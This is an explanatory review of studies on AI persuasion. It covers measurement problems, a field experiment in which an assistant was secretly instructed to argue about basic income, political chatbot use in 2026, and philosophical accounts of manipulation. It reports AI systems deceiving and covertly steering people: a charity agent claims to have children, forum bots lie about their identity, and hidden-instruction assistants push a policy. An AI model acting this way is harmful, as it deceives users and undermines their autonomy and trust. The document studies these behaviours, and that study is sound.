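Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, can't explain all the results. In the levers study, people could guess the purpose equally well with either version of GPT-4o, yet the newer version moved them 3.5 points further. The election chatbots shifted candidate preference by about 3 points in the United States and roughly 10 in Canada and Poland, although Americans may also be less willing to give the expected answer when the subject is Donald Trump. Differences between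 conditions are therefore better evidence than the overall size of the shift, which a demand effect could increase in every condition.

One remedy is to hide the study's aim from participants. The models in the petition experiments had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, though a petition at the end of the conversation strongly hints at it. Researchers can also ask the question again weeks later in a seemingly unrelated survey. To measure the demand effect itself, they can tell a random half of participants that they expect agreement to rise, and the other half that they expect it to fall. If the two halves give similar answers, few participants are answering to please the researchers.

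### Loyal answers

The American experiment asked for a single rating from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), which encourages people to declare a side. A Trump supporter with new doubts may still answer 100 out of loyalty, and the study will then underestimate the effect. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the study, added that an answer of 50 could mean liking or disliking both candidates equally, or having no interest in either. Separate ratings for each candidate would distinguish these cases.

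For factual beliefs, researchers can pay people for correct answers, which gives them a financial reason to say what they believe rather than answer out of loyalty to a group. This doesn't work for attitudes, which have no correct answer. Researchers can instead give people a chance to act on their attitude by giving something up, such as part of their pay.

### Being asked twice

Asking people for their opinion before a conversation may change the answer they give afterwards. Some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and the levers study may have encouraged this by having participants write down their reasons before the conversation. Others may think seriously about an issue only because someone has asked them about it.

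If the first question influences the treatment and control groups equally, comparing them cancels out its effect. The comparison doesn't remove the effect if the question changes how people respond to the agent, for instance by making them defend the view they have just written down. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues nevertheless asked the same three policy questions before and after, and cited recent methodological work to support this.

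A study can test for the problem by leaving out the first question for a random half of the treated group and a random half of the control group. If the effect is 7 points among people who answered twice and 10 among people who answered once, the first question has made people more resistant. But the estimate from people who answered once is much less precise.

### People who leave and people who never came

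Randomly assigned groups are alike at the start, but may not stay that way if people drop out. Someone who finds the chatbot's arguments infuriating may close the window, and measuring only the people who stay will make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. If 4% of the treated group leave, and their final answers would have averaged 30 points below the average of those who stayed, the group's measured average is too high by $0.04 \times 30 = 1.2$ points.

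In the levers study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a group, and there was some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind. GPT-4.5's effect in the third experiment fell only from 10.5 to 10.1 points. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because some of those who dropped out may have turned against the policy.

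The people who enroll in these studies are also unusual. All seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues recruited through Prolific, MTurk or Lucid, websites where people answer surveys or do small tasks for pay. Many come back repeatedly. The 76,977 participants counted in the levers study's three experiments used only 42,357 different Prolific accounts.

Weighting the results of "The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI" to match the British census on age, sex and education didn't change them substantially. But weights can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as a willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which effects among online workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. That suggests paid samples are better for comparing the persuasiveness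 of two methods than for estimating how far either would move the public.

Payment doesn't explain all the attention people gave the models. Participants in the levers study could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

### How long the effect lasts

Asking again after some weeks shows whether people kept their new view.

| Study | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Time | Share left |
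|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers, first conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 1 month | 36% |
| Levers, second conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 1 month | 42% |
| Levers, 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 1 month | 50% |
| US election | about 3 points | about 1 point | 41 days | 34% |

The conversation in the first row was 2.9 points more persuasive than the written message on the day, but only about 0.1 points more persuasive after a month. The margin of error is close to 2 points, so a modest advantage could have remained. Still, the extra persuasion from a conversation seems to fade faster than the persuasion that reading could have achieved.

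Changes in belief about conspiracy theories faded less than changes in voters' views. In the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, belief was still about 20% lower two months after the conversation, with no sign that the effect was shrinking. This may be because voters keep hearing from both sides during a campaign, whereas few people hear new arguments for the conspiracy theory they discussed.

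Two measurements can't show whether an effect is still fading or has levelled off. An effect that falls from 8.8 to 3.2 points in a month could be halving about every three weeks, which would leave less than half a point after three months. It could also have dropped to 3.2 points within days and stayed there. Only further follow-ups can distinguish these two cases.

If part of the measured shift in people's answers disappears within a month, that part may never have been a change of belief, since someone who was only being polite has no reason to give the same answer again. Any shift that remains is stronger evidence, though it comes only from people who answered the follow-up survey.

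### From attitude to action

Studies of persuasion often measure different things. In the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues combined, ten measured attitudes or something close to them, one measured what people intended to do, and one measured behaviour, by recording whether people chose the quiz answer that the persuader recommended. Two of the ten used people's own ratings of how effective a message was, which can exaggerate its influence. Expressing all these results in standard deviations puts them on one scale but doesn't make a rating of a message equivalent to a change of mind.

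The petition experiments measured attitudes and actions in the same people. British adults each discussed one of ten petitions with a model, for about seven minutes on average. The petitions supported causes such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of mother pigs and proportional representation. Anyone who wanted to sign had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

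Talking to a persuasive model, compared with a neutral chat, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. The first experiment also tested other actions. People who talked to the persuasive model gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when they could switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. They also did slightly more of a dull clicking task that earned money for the cause, but this result was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

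In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, which most researchers would consider a small effect. The models would have seemed weak from that figure alone, but they raised the signing rate by nearly 20 percentage points.

Attitude change was also a poor guide to which strategy worked best. The eight strategies raised support by 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but all of them raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. A model that could combine all the techniques got the most signatures, followed by one that had people plan when, where and how they would sign. In the first experiment, the versions from which people said they learned more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and signing was −0.15.

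These results show that an attitude scale can't stand in for a count of signatures, but they don't prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. The near-zero correlation between the two effects in the first experiment is very imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55. The versions of the agent also differed little in how many signatures they got, so chance accounts for more of the differences between them, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

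A signature is also a limited measure, because signing takes a minute or two and people in a paid survey had already set the time aside. Hackenburg and colleagues say that more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet, needs to be tested separately.

### Simulated people as substitutes

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the listener when they train or compare agents. Simulation also lets them return to the same point in a conversation, change one sentence and see how the same listener responds, which no experiment on people can do.

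Simulated listeners can help find promising agents. In the donation experiment by Hong and colleagues, people and simulated users gave the most to the same two agents. But across all six agents, the human and simulated rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, and six agents are too few to establish how reliable such a ranking is.

Simulated users are less trustworthy for measuring the size of an effect, because they are often too agreeable. In the customer-service study by Phan and colleagues, agents succeeded with simulated users about 20 percentage points more often than with real ones. Developers train language models to be cooperative, and a simulated donor has no money to lose. Simulated users also can't show whether a real person would still hold the view a month later or would sign a petition.

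Running more simulations doesn't close the gap between simulated listeners and people. If people move by 7 points and simulated listeners by 12, ten thousand simulated conversations will give a very precise estimate that is still 5 points too high. Researchers can correct for the gap by testing some of the same agents on people, but the correction may fail for a new agent that has learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses.

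Another approach is to predict people's reactions from data on real conversations instead of asking a model to play a person. The levers study did this with the second model that chose the chatbot's replies. The second model made open models more persuasive, but with commercial models it made no difference in one experiment (−0.1 points) and helped a little in the next (0.8 points). The researchers could find these effects only by testing the chatbots on people.

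## Do the effects found in studies appear in ordinary use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them. Such an experiment measures how persuasive a conversation is once it takes place. A chatbot's influence on the public also depends on how many people ever have such a conversation:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{average effect on those reached}$$

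If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one in fifty users has such a conversation, the average shift across all users is 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in the levers study that they didn't know whether people would keep up long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

The experiments could also understate the danger. Their participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, but people can use an everyday assistant for weeks, long enough to come to trust it and hear its arguments repeatedly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by doing something similar less openly.

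### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for an assistant they had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. It could search the web, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, participants used it for paid tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

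The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, but 632 of these people would have one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

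The assistant's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences about basic income to conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions.

Even so, only a third of the group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the topic. The assistant brought it up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

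Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden instruction may have changed no votes or nearly 4 in 100. Seven weekly surveys during that time detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

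### Everyone assigned and everyone reached

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes everyone who had the altered assistant, even those whose assistant never mentioned basic income. A company would need this figure to know how a changed instruction would affect its users as a whole, but the figure doesn't measure how far the arguments moved the people who received them.

Comparing people who encountered the topic with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may hold different views from those who ask about recipes. Velez and colleagues instead divided the intention-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that the random assignment caused. Having the altered assistant raised the share of people with at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 partly because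 the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing that side.) If the instruction did nothing to the people it didn't reach, the whole average effect must come from the 51% it did reach:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

The paper reports 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures. The calculation assumes that the instruction influenced people only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If the more neutral mentions also had some effect, 0.068 is slightly too high.

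| Estimate | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, everyone assigned | 0.034 |
| Hidden instruction, people reached | 0.068 |
| Hidden instruction, people reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

If rarity alone explained the gap, the average effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18. It was less than a fifth of that, so the hidden arguments must also have been about five times weaker than the open conversation when they did reach someone.

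### Why the hidden arguments were weaker

In a separate online experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, one of the assistant's two models, shifted people's views on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. The other model, DeepSeek V3.2, shifted them by 0.56.

Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main problem either. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. These people discussed social media at length, whereas the remarks about basic income were brief and left little room for the facts that seem to make AI persuasive. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with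 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may explain another part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had raised a suitable subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This is only suggestive, because people chose when to talk about money. But the effect of the social media instruction also faded, to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

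In the levers study, 36% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would shrink to 0.13, still about twice 0.068. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden instruction had so little effect, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 lasted.

They also found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the study was too small to reliably detect the expected effect of one more conversation. The average person in the group had about 1.2 such conversations and moved by 0.034, so one more might add about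 0.03.

### What users noticed

People with the altered assistant were more likely to think it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by 0.11. These differences are small, but the researchers had designed the altered assistant's instruction to avoid suspicion. The open conversation increased the impression of bias by 1.28 standard deviations.

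The altered assistant didn't measurably reduce people's trust or the number of messages they sent. But the message count is weak evidence of how paying customers would behave, because these users were paid to have ten conversations a week.

A company that used its assistant this way would probably persuade more people by having it argue more often or at greater length, but the effort would be easier to notice. Velez and colleagues had a model write openly persuasive replies to messages that had already received a reply with a hidden argument. A program that predicts users' preferences rated the open replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the ones with hidden arguments.

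### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A chatbot is most likely to influence someone politically when that person brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day in November. Velez and colleagues counted conversations about the midterms on their own platform.

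| Conversations | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, late September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Claude, Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
| Experimental assistant, August and September | The midterms | 0.74% |

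At the September rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every twenty weeks and ask for a voting recommendation about once every nineteen years. In practice, some people discuss politics constantly and others never do, and those who discuss it most often probably have the firmest opinions.

The share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data from April and May in which each conversation was sorted by its main topic. Politics was the main topic of about half a percent of conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. In the eight states with a May primary and enough data, the primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%.

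Political use also seems to have grown since the previous national election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity was just over 1% of use in the weeks before that vote. That figure covers all of Anthropic's products, including use by other firms' software, so it isn't directly comparable with the share on Election Day in 2026.

All the company figures are for Claude, and people may use other chatbots differently. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Javaid, 2026) reported that some voters were asking AI to research their ballot or even choose for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a Californian who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by a race with 61 candidates. These reports show that some people use chatbots this way, but not how many.

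### The 2026 midterm campaigns

Campaigns can also start conversations with voters themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that used language models to text with voters. The campaigns gave these agents approved material and instructions. An agent could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, is personally "pretty against AI" but used one because he wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

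Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that response rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700. Even if all of them moved as much as people did in the open conversation about basic income, 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 votes. Opinions of candidates are harder to change, and with the 2.1-point gain from the pro-Harris chatbot in the 2024 election experiment, the campaign would gain about 36 votes.

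Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument is much weaker than the one from reply rates. The advertisements were made with AI, but they were not conversations, which the experiments found more persuasive than campaign videos. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and they would already reflect any voters who changed their minds early. Republicans might also have done even worse without the advertisements. Only a comparison between voters a campaign randomly chose to contact and voters it left alone could settle the question.

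AI has been more persuasive where people were already inviting counterarguments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated forum-style written arguments, and the same model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, and the forum accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim. The experiment still shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid study once it has their attention.

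### How much does a small effect matter?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which is a real advantage but not a radical change. Most of the cost presumably goes to getting people's attention, since generating the text costs very little.

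Tadepalli goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Linch is less certain, but also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch judges AI to be, overall, somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasive ability.

The basic income experiment supports this scepticism mainly because much of its design made persuasion easier than usual. Participants had weak opinions on basic income, the researchers paid them to keep talking, and the platform encouraged them to discuss the economy. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

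Other features probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was restrained, and the models had no special training in persuasion. In the levers study, such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The same proportional increase would raise the effect of the hidden instruction only from 0.034 to about 0.05, but a company could combine training with longer or more frequent arguments. The participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. The experiment covered only one issue, so it can't show how much these features would matter on other issues.

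A small average effect can still be important if it reaches enough people. Among a million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Free Systems makes a similar point about the small share of chatbot conversations that are political. Facebook's executives used to say that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but people still worried about the platform's influence on elections. If people rely on chatbots for more of their decisions, the opportunities for persuasion will also grow.

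The sceptics' argument is weakest for minor contests. Anthropic found that users wanted Claude's help with comparing options or making a choice much more often for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent races. These voters start the conversation themselves, often have no firm opinion and may hear little from anyone else, so neither of the obstacles in the basic income experiment applies. A biased answer could therefore have an effect closer to that of the open conversation.

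Bias can also come from outside the company that runs the chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, in the hope of more favourable answers. Velez and colleagues, who changed only the assistant's instructions, think biased sources could have a larger effect than the one they measured.

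## When does steering become manipulation?

The assistant that slipped remarks about basic income into everyday conversations barely changed anyone's opinion. Many people would still call it manipulative. Manipulation is influence that is objectionable because of the way it works on a person, so whether they are right doesn't depend on how much the assistant changed opinions.

Researchers who study AI disagree about which ways of influencing people are objectionable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. An agent that openly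 makes users feel guilty about closing an app might weaken their reasoning without hiding anything, so two research teams using different definitions could test the same agent and disagree about whether it is manipulative.

Philosophers have tried out several accounts of manipulation on examples. Four agents show where the accounts differ:

- A charity agent tells a donor that it has children of its own.
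- A debater openly argues for one side. It gives only true facts, but it leaves out the other side's and produces them faster than anyone can check.
- An assistant helping with a household budget follows a hidden instruction to add a sentence in favour of a policy.
- A health agent answers a parent's doubts about a vaccine accurately.

All four resemble agents from the experiments, but the debater and the health agent are idealised, since real models also get things wrong.

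### Influence that bypasses reason

Suppose that flashing "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen could make people buy a drink without thinking about it. Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the imaginary version as a clear case of manipulation. It is also the best case for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. This view seems natural because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, which gives people something to think about.

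Hardly any everyday manipulation fits this description. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The trick works only because the voters reason about what they hear, infer that he shares their values, and vote accordingly.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason covers too much if everything other than rational argument counts as bypassing reason. A shocking photograph of a smoker's lung would then be manipulative, and so would wearing a suit to a job interview. Counting some emotional appeals as rational would exclude the photograph, but we would then have to say which appeals are rational, and that is nearly the question the definition was supposed to answer.

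A more promising version holds that manipulation makes people reason worse. Gorin describes a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he doesn't intend to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. What he says is true, and she thinks it over, but he has exploited a common tendency to react differently to the two wordings. This version covers the doctor but not people who manipulate by giving good reasons, and Gorin argues that such people exist.

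### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his view, there are ideals that beliefs, desires and emotions should meet, and a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something other than what matters most to the decision.

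Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example of a manipulator. He gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him unjustifiably suspicious and jealous. Noggle's account also explains how true statements can manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing about them makes you more afraid than the danger warrants.

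On Noggle's account, whether someone is manipulating others depends on that person's own ideals. By this standard, a man who is terrified of vaccines and frightens his neighbours about them is not manipulating them, because he thinks their fear is appropriate. Other philosophers would ask whether the fear is in fact appropriate. The choice of standard matters for a language model, which may have no view of its own about what people ought to fear.

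Pressure is harder for the account to explain. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, she believes nothing false and has good reason to worry. Nagging and peer pressure don't need trickery either.

### Pressure short of coercion

Another account places manipulation between persuasion, which puts no pressure on people, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This isn't coercion, because the patient could have refused, but the pressure means it isn't persuasion either.

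Defining manipulation as pressure accounts for the husband's lunch and the nagging but not for Iago, who doesn't need to threaten or pester Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that trickery and pressure both cause people to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues in a book from the same year that no definition will work. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases, with no sharp boundary.

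### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The vulnerability may be a bias that most people share, or a private fear or money problem. One of their examples is Facebook's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless, which was described in internal documents that an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

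This account explains why people feel tricked when they find out they were manipulated. A customer who knows that a car salesman is flattering her can allow for the flattery when she decides whether to buy. If she doesn't know, she can't do this, and if she buys the car, she will also be wrong about why she bought it.

Open guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that they are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That may be true of some, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't trying to hide it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends covertness as a good rough indicator of manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt but always careless.

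### Indifference to good reasons

The idea of carelessness came from a puzzle about people who manipulate with the truth. In another of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend that time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Everything they said was true and useful, and you had good reason to trust them. If you later read about the plan in their diary, you would still conclude that they had been manipulating you.

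According to Gorin, a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Good and bad reasons both often work, so a manipulator will use whichever is more effective.

Klenk turns this into a test by asking whether the speaker would have used the same method if it had not helped the other person see their reasons for acting. A manipulator would have, provided it still got results, while a persuader would have chosen a different one. On this view, trickery and pressure do have something in common, because Iago and the husband both choose what works without caring whether it helps anyone see their reasons.

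The test concerns the influencer's method, not their motives in general. A company may put up a poster that accurately lists the benefits of a new medicine, mainly to sell it. Klenk doesn't think the company has to care about the lives of passersby to avoid manipulating them.

The main difficulty is that the test counts so much ordinary behavior as manipulation. It includes the job candidate who wears a suit because suits help people get hired, and who would wear it even if it revealed nothing about his abilities. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that lovers manipulate each other, sometimes innocently. But if manipulation is that common, calling something manipulative is not much of a criticism.

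Klenk's formal definition also requires that a non-manipulative method would in fact reveal reasons. Taken literally, this means that a doctor who sincerely quotes a wrong survival rate is a manipulator. It is odd to call that carelessness about reasons, since the doctor was trying to provide them.

### Can a program manipulate anyone?

Most of these accounts refer to what a manipulator attempts, intends or cares about, and it isn't obvious that a program does any of these things. Carroll and colleagues therefore examine four conditions that a definition for AI might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

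A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. You can check for this by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the charity agent, one arrow leads from what it says to what the donor believes, and another from that belief to the gift, which is the reward. So the agent has an incentive to change the donor's beliefs, whether or not the new beliefs are true.

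An incentive to influence people doesn't prove that a system manipulates them, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without that incentive. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating characters in novels, even if nothing in its training rewards it for influencing anyone.

Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. During training, a system may try out remarks at random and make a cruel one once, and it would be strange to call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious or that its designers are no longer responsible.

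They describe several tests of intent, including one modelled on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The charity agent arguably intends to get donations, since it chooses among possible utterances, estimates the gift each will lead to, and receives the gift as its reward. But its training gave it no information about whether donors believed it had children, so it may intend to get the money without intending to deceive anyone.

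This matters most for the trickery account, which requires an attempt to induce a faulty state of mind. Marcia Baron has argued that people can manipulate without such an attempt, if they aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they do it. A reward that counts dollars but doesn't penalize lies seems to build this recklessness into a program.

Researchers disagree about how to measure intent and how much of it a definition of manipulation should require. Without an intent condition, the definition would include accidental influence. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* looks for a middle way by asking whether an influence is non-accidental, which the influence of generative AI can be.

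Covertness is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But the teenager's parents may fit neither case, because they know what he is doing and may give in without agreeing, even though they could easily refuse. It is also unclear what people would have to be unaware of. They might not know how the developer trained a system, how it chooses its words, or that they are talking to a program.

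Most people mainly want to prevent harm, but harm is also the condition that depends most on values. One test is whether people are worse off than they would have been without the system, but people may disagree about what counts as worse, especially in politics. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that, under this definition, a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning would count as manipulative, because it is designed to change what pupils know.

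The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to deal with machines that seem to manipulate without intending to. One can deny that manipulation requires intent, deny that machines manipulate, say that they do so in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The last answer is the most useful for the charity agent. The agent's claim to be a parent appeared in a published sample conversation, so anyone who later used it to raise money could have known about the claim.

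### The four agents compared

| Account | Charity agent with "children" | Fast, one-sided debater | Assistant with a hidden policy | Accurate health agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if someone meant to mislead | Only if it aims at a false impression | Yes, about why the remark is there | No |
| Pressure | Slightly | Only if it wears people down | No | No |
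| Hidden influence | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes, if irrelevant facts would do as well | Probably | Depends on why it is accurate |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | Probably, if losing a dollar counts as harm | No, if people know its aim | Unclear | No |

In all four cases people think about what they read, so none of the agents counts as manipulative under the strict version of the bypassing account. That is a good reason to reject it as a full definition, because the charity agent's lie is a very clear case of manipulation. The donor knows that the agent wants money but not that it invented its family, and the lie plays on a parent's sympathy for another parent.

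Whether the debater is manipulating people depends on what they expect. In court, everyone knows that opposing lawyers each present one side. If people know that the debater also presents only one side, its influence is largely in the open, although they still can't see which facts it left out. Someone who expected a balanced summary would have a much stronger complaint. On Noggle's account, it also matters whether the debater, or whoever instructed it, regards the missing facts as important.

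The assistant is the strongest example in favor of the hidden influence account. The sentence about the policy may be a good argument, and a user might welcome it from a friend. It is objectionable because it comes from a supposedly neutral helper acting on the orders of someone the user doesn't know about. A company that sincerely believed in the policy and mentioned it only where it was relevant to the budget could even pass Klenk's test, though it would still be deciding in secret what its users should think about.

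The incentive condition also fits the assistant badly. Nobody rewarded it for changing opinions, and that aim came from its system prompt. Its training arguably rewarded it for following instructions in general, but it is simpler to look at the intentions of whoever wrote the prompt.

The indifference account can have strange implications, as the health agent shows. One version of the agent gives accurate answers because its makers want parents to understand the vaccine, and it would do so even if the answers put some parents off. Another version is rewarded for each booking and is accurate only because accuracy leads to bookings. Both could send a parent the same words, but on Gorin's and Klenk's accounts only the second would be manipulating her.

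She may reasonably feel that she has nothing to complain about, and for a single conversation that is fair. But an agent's policy applies across thousands of conversations, and eventually one will involve a parent whom a misleading answer would persuade more easily than a true one. The two versions will behave differently in that conversation, so indifference is more useful for judging agents than for judging single remarks.

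### Is persuasion by evidence welcome?

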